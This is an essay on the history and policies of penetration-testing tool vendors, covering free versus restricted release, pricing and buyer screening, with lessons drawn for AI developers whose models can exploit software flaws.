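# How penetration-testing tool vendors decided who could buy working exploits, and what carries over to AI models

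## What the tools do and how they came to be sold

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, authorised by its owner to find out how someone could break in. Since the 1990s a small industry has sold software for these tests. The software works as well for a criminal as for a hired consultant, so each vendor has had to decide who may have a copy. AI developers face a similar decision in 2026, now that some models can find and exploit software flaws.

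A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. NIST, the US standards institute, also counts weak security procedures and internal controls, but penetration-testing products deal mostly with software and its settings. An *exploit* is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The *payload* is the code that the exploit delivers to do what the attacker wants once inside, such as copying files, taking screenshots or opening a connection back to the attacker. Exploits and payloads are separate, and hundreds of different exploits can deliver the same payload. This has mattered commercially because a company can build its business on payloads while writing few exploits of its own.

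A *patch* is the software maker's repair for a flaw. It protects only the machines whose owners have installed it, so exploits for long-patched flaws still let people into unpatched machines. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability with no patch yet, or an exploit for one. According to the security company Mondoo's glossary, the name comes from the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw. NIST's glossary entry for *zero day attack* also requires the flaw to be previously unknown, so a flaw the maker had known about for three months and not fixed would not count. For buyers and sellers of exploits, the missing patch is what matters, because machine owners have nothing to install.

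### Three kinds of product

Vulnerability scanners, which check computers for known flaws and report them, normally without breaking in, came first. Christopher Klaus posted his Internet Security Scanner (ISS) free in 1993, and eWEEK's *Plugging Holes in Security* (2001) called the product that grew out of it the first widely available tool of its kind. The CERT Coordination Center, which issued internet security warnings from Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that ISS checks every computer in a range of addresses for several common vulnerabilities but does not attempt to gain access. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema gave away another scanner, SATAN, in April 1995. Venema (1995) wrote in *satan* that it reports problems "without actually exploiting them".

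Nessus followed in 1998. In *Announce : Nessus Alpha 1*, Deraison (1998) offered it free to everyone, with 46 plugins that tested for different flaws. His announcement suggests that scanning and attacking were never fully separate. He wrote that the plugins contain the attacks Nessus launches against the tested machines, and one category was denial of service, meaning tests that can crash a machine.

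A scanner gives the client a long list of possible flaws and no good way to tell which ones matter. SC Media's review *Core Impact* made this complaint about nearly all the tools it compared. An exploit framework packages many exploits so that a tester can choose one and run it against a target to see whether it works. Core Impact, the framework in that review, reported only the flaws it had managed to exploit.

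When Core Impact was new in April 2002, Huger (2002), in *Commercial Pen-testing tool*, told a mailing list for penetration testers that nothing of the sort had been on sale before, apart from scanners. He had tried early versions and was enthusiastic, which is a reason to discount his claim a little. He listed three new features: exploit code written and supported by a company, an audit trail, and work that a tester can reproduce from one engagement to the next. On its web page *Core Certified Exploits*, Core Security still promotes the product for the first of these, saying that testers otherwise fall back on untested code from elsewhere. The company ranks candidates for its library much as an attacker would, and near the top it would put a Windows flaw that can be used remotely, without a password, to get full control.

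CANVAS, from Dave Aitel's company Immunity, existed by February 2003, when Aitel (2003) called it an "exploitation demonstration product" in *./makeunicode2.py release announcement*. On its product page, *CANVAS*, Immunity lists more than 800 exploits and promises buyers the full source code so that they can adapt it.

Metasploit did the same job for free, so any vendor that restricted an exploit framework after 2003 did so while a free one was available. Rapid7 (2012) charted Metasploit's growth from 11 exploits in October 2003 to 177 in March 2007 and 1,000 in December 2012, and credited outsiders with more than half of them. In 2008 the project moved to a permissive licence because, according to the announcement hosted by Rapid7 (2008), the old terms had limited what newer developers could do with the framework. Rapid7 then bought Metasploit and added paid editions while keeping the free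 one. SecurityWeek's *Rapid7 Launches Community Edition of Metasploit Pro* reported that by 2011 the company was also giving away a version with a graphical interface, for staff who wanted to verify vulnerabilities without learning the command line.

Testers use command-and-control frameworks after an exploit has given them access to a machine. They leave a small program, called an implant, on each machine they enter, and it contacts their server to fetch instructions and return results. The main customers are red teams, testers who imitate a real adversary over a longer period to test an organisation's defences. Raphael Mudge launched Cobalt Strike for them in 2012. He says no commercial market for red-team tools existed at the time (reposted in robscurity, *Raphael Mudge*, 2023).

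The first version of Cobalt Strike relied heavily on Metasploit. Mudge announced it as a "big brother" to Armitage, his free interface for Metasploit, with phishing, web attacks and reporting added. Within a year he had also written an implant called Beacon. In a history of his training courses on the Cobalt Strike website, he recalls that he built Beacon as a fallback, but power users came to prefer working with it alone. Version 3.0, released in September 2015, removed the dependence on Metasploit and reorganized the product around Beacon.

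So Cobalt Strike is mostly valuable after its user has broken into a system. Fortra's sales page, *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*, calls Beacon a "post-exploitation payload", and a customer who buys nothing else still has to get in by phishing or with another tool. The question of who may buy "working exploits" should therefore cover implants and the servers that direct them, as well as the code that breaks in.

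Two later rivals, Brute Ratel and Nighthawk, are marketed on their ability to avoid detection. MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Ratel C4* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, dates that product to December 2020 and says it was specifically designed to avoid antivirus and similar monitoring software. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, estimated in 2022 that Brute Ratel could take in more than $1 million over the following year. Nighthawk began as the in-house tool of MDSec, a British testing firm, which dates its first release to December 2021. MDSec's product page, *Nighthawk*, advertises it as the "most advanced and evasive" framework on the market. The advertising sounds sinister, but testers need evasion because an exercise that antivirus stops in the first minute reveals little about the client's other defenses.

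### One test from scan to report

Tarn Freight, an invented haulage company with 300 computers, hires a testing firm. The two sides first agree in writing what the testers may touch. Tarn includes its office network and web servers but excludes the machines that run the warehouse conveyor, because a crash there would stop deliveries. A standard American guide to such work is NIST's Special Publication 800-115 (Souppaya, Scarfone and two colleagues, 2008). Rolling Thunder Security's summary of it, *NIST SP 800-115*, puts the owner's written authorisation in the planning phase, and calls planning the most important phase because errors there carry into every later step.

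The testers start by running a scanner, Nessus, on the 300 addresses overnight. It returns 140 findings, nine of them serious. The testers haven't broken into anything yet, so they don't know which of the nine would let an intruder in.

For that they need an exploit framework. Testers can sometimes load a scanner's results straight into one, and a product announcement, Tenable's *Penetration Testing and Compliance Suite*, advertised this link between Nessus and CANVAS. Tarn's testers use Core Impact. Seven of their nine attempts fail because a firewall blocks them or the scanner misidentified a program's version. The other two succeed, one of them against a file server that has missed a year of patches, where the payload installs an implant, which Core calls an agent.

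A short penetration test could end at this point, with two proven holes. Tarn has paid for a red-team exercise, so the testers pass the file server to Cobalt Strike. Core Impact and Cobalt Strike can hand sessions to each other, according to Outflank's product page *Cobalt Strike*. Beacon now runs on the server and checks in with the testers at intervals. Over the following week the testers find an administrator's password left in a script, use it to reach the payroll system, and stop there without changing anything. Tarn's security staff notice the intrusion on day six.

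The testers then clean up, which Lazarus Alliance's *What Is NIST Special Publication 800-115* describes as removing the traces, restoring the systems and writing a report on the flaws, the methods and the repairs. Cobalt Strike can produce a timeline of the whole operation. Tarn can compare it with its own logs to see what its staff missed for five days, which may be more useful to the company than the finding about the file server.

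### Sellers, dates and prices

Published prices are incomplete, and the older ones come from mailing-list posts. In 2004 a user quoted in *Network Exploitation Tools aka Exploitation Engines* (Aitel, 2004) put the price of CANVAS at about $1,000. A year later Denton (2005), in *cost of Core Impact, Immunity Canvas*, identified a figure of $25,000 a year for Core Impact as the government rate and said that security professionals paid a little more. By these figures, Core Impact cost about 25 times as much as CANVAS, a product of the same kind. Prices still do not reflect how dangerous a tool is. At its cheapest, Cobalt Strike costs less than a one-year licence for Nessus Professional, which is a scanner.

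| Product | Kind | Seller or author | First sold or released | Free or paid | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS, later Internet Scanner | Scanner | Christopher Klaus; Internet Security Systems from 1994 | 1993 | Free, then also a paid version | – |
| SATAN | Scanner | Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema | 1995 | Free | – |
| Nessus | Scanner | Renaud Deraison; now Tenable | 1998 | Free at first; Professional edition paid | $4,790 a year in 2026 (Tenable) |
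| Core Impact | Exploit framework | Core Security, now part of Fortra | 2002 | Paid | About $25,000 a year in 2005 (Denton); now $9,450 to $12,600 per user a year for the Basic and Pro editions (Core Security) |
| CANVAS | Exploit framework | Immunity | By February 2003 | Paid | About $1,000 in 2004 (user's figure in Aitel) |
| Metasploit | Exploit framework | HD Moore and others; later Rapid7 | 2003 | Free framework; paid Pro edition | – |
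| Cobalt Strike | Command and control | Strategic Cyber LLC; Fortra since 2020 | 2012 | Paid | From $3,540 per user a year, US bundle price (Fortra) |
| Brute Ratel C4 | Command and control | Dark Vortex | 2020 | Paid | $2,500 per user in 2022 (Unit 42) |
| Nighthawk | Command and control | MDSec | 2021 | Paid | £7,500 or $10,000 per user a year in 2024, minimum three users (MDSec) |

### The seller's problem

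The scan, the exploit and Beacon in the Tarn example would all run the same way for a thief with no written authorisation. Deraison's announcement told people to use Nessus only against "*your* own network", but an instruction like that restrains only people who were going to behave anyway.

The maker of such a tool must first decide whether to restrict it. Farmer and Venema gave SATAN away, while Klaus turned ISS into a commercial product, partly to avoid worrying about abuse or lawsuits. A seller who restricts a tool must then decide whom to approve, and what limits to build into the product in case an approved customer or one of its employees proves untrustworthy. But sellers also have a financial incentive to sell more widely. MDSec explained in a 2022 blog post, *Nighthawk*, that it started selling its private tool to pay for more research and a growing team of developers, although it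 had for years watched attackers abuse other companies' frameworks.

Some copies will get out whatever the seller does. MDSec, whose staff break into systems for a living, concedes that people can crack any licensing system, so a seller also needs a plan for when that happens. Immunity needed one as early as September 2003, when people kept sending the penetration testers' mailing list a link to a pirated copy of CANVAS on a Chinese site. Huger (2003), in *CANVAS Posts*, refused to pass the link on and reported that some of the posters were upset and thought this was unfair censorship.

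## Free release or restricted sale: the disputes over ISS and SATAN

Christopher Klaus posted ISS to Usenet, a public network of discussion groups, on 29 September 1993. Two days later, *Internet Security Scanner* (Nijssen, 1993) reported that "potential hackers" had started scanning internet domains within hours of the posting. Nijssen worked for CERT-NL, which handled security incidents for institutions on the Dutch network SURFnet. He gave no count of the scans and did not explain how he knew who ran them. Some may have come from curious administrators trying the new tool.

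ISS checked only for flaws that specialists already knew about, such as guest accounts with trivial passwords, old debugging commands left on in mail programs, and disks that a computer shared with everyone. CERT, the American response team, nevertheless judged that ISS raised the threat, because it combined all the checks in one automated program that anyone could get. An intruder no longer had to know about each flaw and try it by hand.

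CERT advised administrators to run ISS on their own computers to see what an attacker would see, and told them where to download it. It did not call for Klaus to take the program down. Nijssen offered to send a copy to any site's security contact who could not download it.

### Why Klaus started selling ISS

Klaus kept the next major version, ISS 2.0, off the public servers. In May 1994 a subscriber signing himself Dan (1994), in *new iss stuff*, copied the announcement to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. Klaus gave two reasons in it. Network owners had complained about scans coming from other organisations, so version 2.0 had a built-in control over which addresses each copy could scan. Intruders had also been learning about new flaws from the checks in each release. The new version had more than 80 extra checks, with results so clear that even a novice could use them to penetrate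 most networks on the internet. (That is a warning, and also a good advertisement.)

Klaus also charged a fee to help pay for development. The old version stayed free on a public server, so the restriction covered only the new one. He could not have recalled the old version anyway, since people had been copying it since the previous autumn.

Klaus (1995) explained his decision to sell ISS more fully in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, which he posted to Bugtraq on 9 April 1995, four days after SATAN came out. He wrote that he had begun ISS in his spare time, for his own use, and that others had talked him into posting it. He then received a lot of grateful mail. He decided that only a commercial product would let him work on ISS full time and add new checks without worrying that someone would abuse each one. Selling it also removed his fear of being sued. He mentioned talk that somebody might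 sue Farmer over SATAN. One free version of ISS had contained a bug that could make it scan networks the user had not chosen, and he thought this might make him liable.

All these motives favoured selling, so it is hard to tell how much the worry about abuse mattered on its own. Klaus complained that SATAN was "control-free" and wanted authors to release such code under more controlled circumstances. Yet in the same message he advertised a free ISS 1.3 that he said included many more checks than SATAN. His best evidence for control was that he had heard of no crackers using the commercial ISS 2.1, which he attributed to the limits on where each copy could scan. This evidence is thin because it comes from the seller, the product was at most a year old, and an intruder who had secretly obtained a copy would not have told him.

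### SATAN comes out free

Farmer and Venema first promised SATAN in December 1993, in their paper *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*. They wrote that administrators often knew of only the most trivial attacks, and they described break-ins from the intruder's side to change that. Farmer had worked at CERT and had already given away one security checker, COPS. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that they never dreamed people would care about the program they mentioned in the paper. But people did, and the press had more than a year to get excited before SATAN came out.

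On the eve of SATAN's release, Brown (1995) wrote in the *Independent*, in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, that the program would put enormous power into the hands of malicious hackers. He quoted an industry newspaper's comparison with "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes", and a prominent internet figure who thought Farmer ought to be shot. But he also pointed out that others had already published every flaw SATAN looked for, though in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find the information. He added that SATAN ran only under Unix, which few people outside universities and large companies had. Farmer told him that most people would do right and that the real bad guys on the internet were billion-dollar companies, but neither answer addressed the risk from people who would misuse the program.

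Farmer lost his job over SATAN. He had joined Silicon Graphics, a computer maker, a few months earlier, and says he told his boss about the program before he started. Just before the release, a vice president and some lawyers who claimed to know nothing about it told him he could release SATAN to the company's customers, turn it into a Silicon Graphics product, drop it, or leave. The first two options were forms of restricted distribution, and the second was close to what Klaus had chosen. Farmer rejected the first three and left. Brown wrote that the company fired him, while Farmer called it a mutual agreement to get away from each other. He then went back to an earlier employer, Sun Microsystems.

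Defenders had some warning of the release. Farmer and Venema let CERT examine a test version, and on 3 April CERT's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) announced the date and hour of the release. The advisory listed the flaws that SATAN looked for and gave advice on each. Defenders had only two days to repair their networks, but the flaws were old and CERT had published guidance on several of them years before.

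CERT also discussed SATAN with response teams in Australia and Germany and with CIAC, the US Energy Department's team. All three later distributed it, and Venema listed their servers among the download sites he posted to Usenet on 13 April. Meanwhile, CIAC was helping people defend against the program. It published Fisher's *A Look at SATAN* (1995) in a special issue of its newsletter and, a month later, its own *Protecting IBM AIX Systems Against SATAN* (1995). As with ISS, the people responsible for defending networks wanted administrators to have the tool even though they expected intruders to use it.

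CERT also worried about accidents. SATAN had an exploratory mode that moved from the chosen computer to others connected with it, and it could end up scanning networks that the user had no right to test. *Dangers of SATAN*, part of the program's documentation, described the same risk. Farmer and Venema gave users settings for the maximum distance from the starting point, the only sites to scan, and the sites never to scan. Anyone running SATAN could change these settings, so they helped a careful administrator avoid mistakes but did not stop an intruder. The seller of ISS 2.0 built the limit into the program, and later vendors tied such limits to licence keys.

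On 10 April, CERT's *Vulnerability in SATAN* (1995) announced that SATAN had a security flaw of its own. Users controlled the program through a web browser, and a password in the addresses of its pages kept other people out. Some browsers, including Netscape, sent the address of the last page, and so the password, to the next website the user visited. Anyone who obtained the password while SATAN was running could execute commands on the user's machine, typically with full control of it.

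Farmer and Venema had released a repaired version by 11 April. CERT also had to correct its advisory, in which it had wrongly stated that the new SATAN would check other systems for this flaw and had overstated how many systems the flaw affected. It passed on reports of modified copies of SATAN and told people to check Venema's digital signature before trusting a download. Free copying makes tampering easier, since users get used to downloading the program from whichever server is nearest.

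### Did break-ins rise?

On 9 April, four days after SATAN's release, Klaus joked that the internet had survived the hordes of hackers armed with it. It was still a little early to judge its effect. The best later evidence is Howard's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* (1997), which examined CERT's records of 4,299 incidents.

Reports to CERT had grown by 41% to 62% a year since 1990, but they stopped growing in 1995, the year SATAN was released. CERT received 1,280 reports in 1994 and 1,277 in 1995, including some false alarms. In both years, intruders gained full control of a machine in about 30 incidents a month. The internet was growing quickly, so break-ins per connected computer were falling.

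One measure, the number of sites involved each day in successful break-ins, did spike in June 1995, two months after SATAN's release. But it had also spiked in February 1994, more than a year before the release, so such spikes could happen without SATAN.

Howard also counted the tools that CERT's staff had noted. Scanners appear in 111 incidents, with ISS in 93 and SATAN in 21. Trojan horses, malicious programs disguised as ordinary ones, appear in 450, and sniffers, which capture passwords and other data as they cross a network, appear in 245. The higher count for ISS does not show that it was the more dangerous scanner despite Klaus's restrictions, because the count combines the free versions with the paid one and SATAN was public for only the last nine months of the period.

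Howard warned that the staff did not record tools systematically, and some of the dates are odd. The earliest incident with SATAN dates from September 1994, about seven months before its release, and the earliest with ISS from February 1993, about seven months before Klaus posted it. Early copies may have circulated. Another possibility is that Howard dated each incident by its first report, and some incidents lasted many months, so a scanner that turned up late would carry an early date.

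CERT's records probably missed most scanning in any case. In November and December 1996 Farmer used SATAN to scan about 2,200 systems, including those of banks, newspapers and federal institutions, and published the results as *Shall We Dust Moscow?*. In *Testing methodology* he reported only four responses from the 469 randomly chosen hosts, and a still lower rate from the rest. This suggests that few sites would have noticed an intruder running the same scans. Many sites presumably missed break-ins too, although these are harder to overlook than scans.

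Other figures from 1995 don't settle whether break-ins rose after SATAN's release. In July CERT (1995) reported a surge in IP spoofing, in which an attacker forges the address that network traffic comes from, but SATAN did not look for this problem. Calls to CERT's hotline fell that year, which CERT (1996) attributed to its own advice that sites should write instead. So there is no good evidence of a rise, but the records are too patchy to rule out a modest one. Howard called the effect of full disclosure on security unclear and hotly debated, and left the comparison between disclosing a flaw and its later exploitation to future research.

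### The argument against a "white hats" list

In *Philosophical Musings*, part of the SATAN documentation, Farmer and Venema explained why they had not limited SATAN to "white hats", people who would use it for defence. They wrote that history had shown such attempts only made things worse. "Undesirable" people would get the tools anyway, and people with legitimate needs would go without because the limits were "inherently arbitrary and unfair". They gave no examples from this history, so their argument depends on the other three claims.

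For skilled attackers in 1995, the first claim was probably right. Even Klaus, who was selling the restricted product, wrote that crackers already had their own tools. The Trojan horses and sniffers that Howard described support him. The pirated copy of CANVAS that turned up in 2003 is an even better example, but it came eight years too late for Farmer and Venema to use.

But the critics were mostly worried about unskilled attackers. CERT and Brown both thought the new danger came from gathering scattered knowledge into one easy program, which would help people who already had that knowledge the least. A restriction that experts get around in a week might still keep a tool away from novices for a year. Farmer and Venema's argument is weakest where they treat "undesirable" people as one group who all get every tool.

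They didn't fully act on it either. Venema admitted on Usenet that they also had much more intrusive tools, but wrote that "giving them away to the world at large is not the goal". They released the program that reported flaws and held back the ones that went further. This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but if limiting distribution only makes things worse, it is hard to see why they should have drawn one. The makers of Metasploit later drew it somewhere else.

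The complaint about arbitrary limits fits the Silicon Graphics offer well. Owning one of the company's workstations doesn't show that someone is honest, and an honest administrator with another make of computer would have got nothing. Charging a price has a similar defect, because a thief may have more money than a university department. CIAC's own checker, the Security Profile Inspector, could find the same flaws as ISS, but in the 1993 advisory CIAC invited US government agencies to ask for it, not companies or Dutch universities.

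Farmer and Venema had a good case against crude limits, but they wrote as if all limits were crude when better criteria were available. ISS 2.0 limited whose network a copy could scan, which is close to what separates a test from an attack. CERT-NL already knew the security contacts at the institutions it served, and Nijssen was willing to send them copies of ISS. A list of such contacts would not have been arbitrary, although it would have left out independent consultants and hobbyists, and somebody would have had to maintain it.

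A restriction would have put some honest users at a disadvantage. The free version of ISS still checked for older flaws, but only the paid version had the newer checks, including one for a recent mail-server flaw that had let intruders past firewalls. Administrators who couldn't afford the paid version therefore lacked the checks that mattered most at the time.

Nobody seems to have measured how much free scanners helped, and Farmer's survey is discouraging. In *Conclusions and Recommendations* he classed 68% of the 660 bank systems as vulnerable, about half of them in the more serious of his two categories. He called these numbers upper limits, since he had avoided intrusive tests and could not confirm the problems. Still, SATAN had been free for a year and a half by then. It helped only administrators who ran it and then fixed what it found, and many evidently had not done both.

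### Metasploit and Nessus choose again

By the 2000s the makers of free tools were arguing more about competitors than about criminals. Metasploit is the clearest case because its developers gave away working exploits, a much bigger step than giving away a scanner. In 2008 HD Moore, one of the original developers, told the history of its licences without mentioning criminals, in a post now on Rapid7's site, *Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing*.

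Moore and his colleagues released the first versions of Metasploit under a choice of two open-source licences. One was the GPL, which lets anyone use and change a program but requires those who distribute it to share the source code. When Metasploit had around 50,000 users, some companies' use of it began to annoy them. One vendor sold laptops with Metasploit installed purely to demonstrate that its own product could detect it, and never sent back a bug fix. Another bought Google advertising on the name "Metasploit" for a commercial product that seemed to match the framework exploit for exploit. That company had used the code as a reference without copying it. Moore conceded that the licence allowed both and found the second "truly offensive".

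For version 3.0, the developers set up a company to own the code and hired a lawyer to write stricter terms, which still allowed commercial use but were meant to prevent companies from turning the project's own code against it. Two of the three original developers later left. In 2008 Moore chose a permissive BSD licence to give the newer developers more freedom. It lets people reuse the code even in closed commercial products. He expected some commercial abuse but thought the project was by then strong enough to withstand it.

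None of these changes affected who could get the exploits. Intruders could download Metasploit under all three sets of terms, and copyright conditions were unlikely to deter them.

Nessus went in the opposite direction, from open source to closed. Renaud Deraison had founded a company, Tenable, around his free scanner in 2002. On 5 October 2005 he announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but not released under the GPL. The announcement survives in *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*, a message by Fyodor (2005), who wrote the network scanner Nmap. He told his readers that they would not get the new version's source code and could not redistribute the program.

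*Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) reported Deraison's two main reasons for closing the source. Other companies were selling or renting machines with Nessus inside, so Tenable was "fueling" its own competition. He also wrote that virtually nobody outside the company had contributed to the scanning engine in six years, although 75,000 organisations used it. In an interview for NewsForge's *Nessus 3.0 to abandon GPL licensing*, his co-founder Ron Gula added a third reason, which Farmer and Venema had not considered. Many large organisations did not allow open-source software, so the open licence was keeping some honest users away.

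Some users did not believe the claim about contributions. One complained that Tenable rejected volunteers' plugins when it planned to sell its own. George Theall, a Tenable employee who had written dozens of plugins as a volunteer, remembered one or two rejections and said that each time another volunteer had submitted a plugin first.

Tenable had already begun charging for immediate access to new plugins, which everyone else received seven days later. From February 2005, consultants also had to fax in a request for permission before using Nessus on a job. Klaus had also kept his newest checks for paying customers, partly, he said, to keep the checks from intruders. Tenable's delay would have had a little of the same effect for a week, but Gula described it only as something customers paid to avoid. The fax form is a fair example of the burden that Farmer and Venema had predicted for honest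 users, since an intruder was unlikely to have sent one.

Deraison promised to keep maintaining Nessus 2 under the GPL. NewsForge pointed out that Tenable could not withdraw the old releases and that anyone could keep developing them. *GPL Nessus Forks* (Fendley, 2005) listed two projects already doing so by 18 October.

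## Screening the buyer

The firm that tested Tarn Freight had to buy Core Impact and Cobalt Strike before it could use them, so each vendor had to decide whether to sell to it. *Screening* means the seller's checks on who an applicant is, where they are and what they will do with the product. No vendor has published its whole procedure, but several have described parts of it, and together these descriptions are enough to follow an enquiry from start to finish.

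### From enquiry to decision

When a testing firm applies through a vendor's website, the vendor first checks whether the firm is real. In 2022 Brute Ratel's developer, Chetan Nayak, and his team checked an applicant's business and work history and looked for an official business email address and domain, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*. They accepted payment only by bank transfer, to make sure the money came from a legitimate source. This relies partly on the bank's own checks, since the bank has presumably identified its customer. The email address is weaker evidence, because anyone can register a domain for a few dollars.

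MDSec asks Nighthawk buyers for details of their registered company and gives most of them a two-hour online demonstration. The demonstration also lets MDSec meet the buyer, so a criminal who wants to stay anonymous would have to send somebody else to the call.

Vendors next check the buyer's location, using either a list of countries they sell to or a list of countries they don't. MDSec sells only where its existing British export licences allow: the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the United States. It could apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere but has chosen not to. Outflank's *Request Pricing* lists 20 countries where OST, its set of red-team tools, is not available. MDSec would reject a bank in Singapore at this step, while Outflank would go on to read its application.

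Outflank's list of 20 excluded countries includes all of Ukraine, while Tenable, which sells the Nessus scanner, excludes only Crimea and the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Outflank gives no reason for the wider exclusion. The rule shuts out defenders such as the security staff of a Ukrainian power company, who have as good a reason as anyone to rehearse an attack by a capable adversary.

MDSec also asks where the end users are, because a company registered in Lisbon may have testers in a country that MDSec would refuse.

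The vendor then compares the applicant's name with government lists of people and companies it may not supply. Rapid7's *Notice of U.S. Export Controls for Restricted Products* names four American lists: the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and the Commerce Department's Denied Persons, Entity and Unverified lists. The Treasury's list is the most relevant to hacking tools because, as Fortra notes, it includes people under sanctions for malicious cyber activity. Software can run this check in seconds. The check catches only people whom a government has already identified and who apply under their own names, so a clean result is weak evidence about an unknown applicant.

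The Lisbon firm may belong to somebody else, so MDSec asks for the ultimate beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls the company at the end of any chain of holding companies. MDSec worries that attackers could set up a shell company in an approved country or buy through a reseller there. Fortra and Rapid7 do not mention owners in their published policies.

American exporters may soon have to look more closely at who owns their buyers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, extended its restrictions on companies on its control lists to some of their affiliates. It suspended the rule that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

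Selling directly avoids the problem of resellers, because the maker at least knows whom it is dealing with. In 2005 a State Department employee, quoted in Denton's message about prices, wrote that Core Impact had no reseller, so buyers had to go to the maker.

At this point the vendor knows who the applicant is but not how they plan to use the tool. Outflank asks for a summary of the planned use, and MDSec asks for documents about it. Fortra weighs whether the applicant has a "plausible use case". The Lisbon firm should find this easy, since it sells red-team exercises and can describe them. None of these vendors mentions asking for a client's written authorisation, although that is what makes a test lawful. A consultancy usually buys a licence before it knows every client it will use the tool for, so the vendor has to judge the consultancy's general account of its business.

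The last step is deciding whether to sell, and an odd detail doesn't have to lead to a refusal. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives American exporters a standard method for handling such details, which it calls "red flags". The exporter asks about the detail and then reviews all the information again. If the answer explains the detail, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

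Cobalt Strike's vendor works much the same way. Mudge wrote in *That time a printer tried to get Cobalt Strike* that when something doesn't add up, "we either collaborate to resolve it, or disengage completely."

Approved customers can then download the product. Fortra makes certain customers sign a statement of allowed uses first, and reports every export sale and trial to the US government. MDSec gives customers accounts protected by multi-factor authentication so that it can trace each download to an individual. The earlier checks don't identify that individual, because the person who downloads the software may not be the person who answered the questions.

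### What each vendor asked

Core Security, which makes Core Impact, has published almost nothing about the questions it asks buyers. People who want to try Core Impact with Cobalt Strike must go through a "brief vetting process, required by the U.S. Government", according to the company's *Cobalt Strike and Core Impact Bundle Trial*. Core Security describes the process for buyers of the Basic edition as "thorough" and says that it covers all users. The company sells only to "responsible buyers" but does not explain how it identifies them.

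Core Security does not name the government rule either. BIS's general guidance asks for less. Unless there are red flags or a specific requirement, an exporter may rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to investigate. Some other rule may lie behind Core Security's process. (It is also easier to tell a customer that the government insists on vetting than that the company does not trust him yet.)

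Immunity sets no conditions on who may buy CANVAS on its product page, and it offers unrestricted use against any address. The company may have checked buyers privately, but it does not tell them to expect a check.

Rapid7 made more effort than the other companies to explain its checks, though the checks had a narrow purpose. When it introduced export checks on licence keys for Metasploit Pro trials and the free Community edition, its legal team verified each application by hand. Applicants outside the United States and Canada had to give a street address and declare any link to a government, because the product's export terms excluded most foreign government users. Rapid7 wrote that it asked only for what the export regulations required, and it did not mention asking applicants what they wanted Metasploit for.

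A criminal in an approved country, with a real address and no government job, could therefore have passed without lying. Anyone who failed could still download the free framework. Rapid7's screening kept the company within the law, but it can't have done much to keep exploits away from criminals.

Brute Ratel's checks tested whether a buyer was a genuine business, and the Center for Internet Security reported that some attackers had passed them with fake American companies. Nayak, the developer, was responsible for the checks, and his limited time may have contributed to these failures. He had another job and worked on the product part-time from its release in December 2020 until January 2022. By May 2022 he had 350 customers, according to Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal*, an average of about 20 new customers a month.

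| Product | Published checks on the applicant | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike (Fortra) | Red flags and location for every trial and order; government lists for exports | Must be plausible |
| Nighthawk (MDSec) | Company details, end-user locations, beneficial owner; approved countries only | Applicant supplies documents |
| OST (Outflank) | Vetting of all prospective users; 20 countries excluded | Applicant supplies a summary |
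| Brute Ratel, 2022 (Center for Internet Security) | Business and work history, business email and domain, bank transfer | Not mentioned |
| Metasploit Pro trials and Community keys (Rapid7) | Street address, embargoed countries, government links | Not mentioned |
| Core Impact (Core Security) | "Thorough" vetting of all users, questions unpublished | Not mentioned |
| CANVAS (Immunity) | No policy on the product page | Not mentioned |

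### The printer that asked for a trial

Mudge's company, Strategic Cyber, once received a trial request for Cobalt Strike from a detective in a small-town police department. The email address began with "biz350" and ended in the department's .gov domain. Mudge and his colleagues took it for a general purchasing address, which some organisations have.

Most of the steps above gave no reason to refuse the request. The police department existed, the address was its own, and its location raised no concern. The published policy promises checks against government lists only for exports, and an American police department was very unlikely to be on one anyway. A police department also has no hidden owner to look for.

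The company refused a small police department a trial for lack of a plausible use. Mudge could not see why a department that size would need a tool for red teams. He wondered whether a patrolman was spending the department's time and money on the OSCP, a qualification for penetration testers.

A few days later the applicant wrote again from the same address, in very strange English. This time the sender's name appeared as "Minolta Copier". A search showed that biz350 was a model of internet-connected office printer and copier. Mudge concluded that someone had broken into the department's systems and was writing from there. He called to warn the department, and had to persuade the police dispatcher that he was not running a scam.

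The identity checks failed here because the evidence was genuine. The police department was real, but the applicant was somebody else using its email. An intruder who controls part of an organisation's network can use its name, address and reputation, but can't so easily change what the organisation does. BIS gives a similar example among its red flags, a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Checking that the bakery exists would not help, because the order makes no sense for a bakery.

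The vendor was also lucky in who the victim was. If the printer had belonged to a bank with its own red team, the request would have made sense and might well have succeeded. Checking whether a buyer has a plausible use for the product works best when the attacker takes whatever identity he can get, and less well when he picks one to suit the product. A phone call would be a better defence against the second kind of attacker. Mudge phoned the department only after he had worked out what had happened. If he had phoned the detective through the department's switchboard at the start, he would probably have discovered the fraud at once. He does not say whether such calls are part of the normal process.

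Mudge and his colleagues did not know about the break-in when they refused. They would also have refused a real detective who wanted to study for a qualification.

### Why the law makes sellers ask

Vendors also have a legal reason to ask about use, because in many countries supplying a hacking tool can itself be a crime. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires states that join to criminalise making, selling or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime (Council of Europe, 2025). The offence applies when the supplier acts without right and intends someone to use the program for such a crime. The article exempts supply for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

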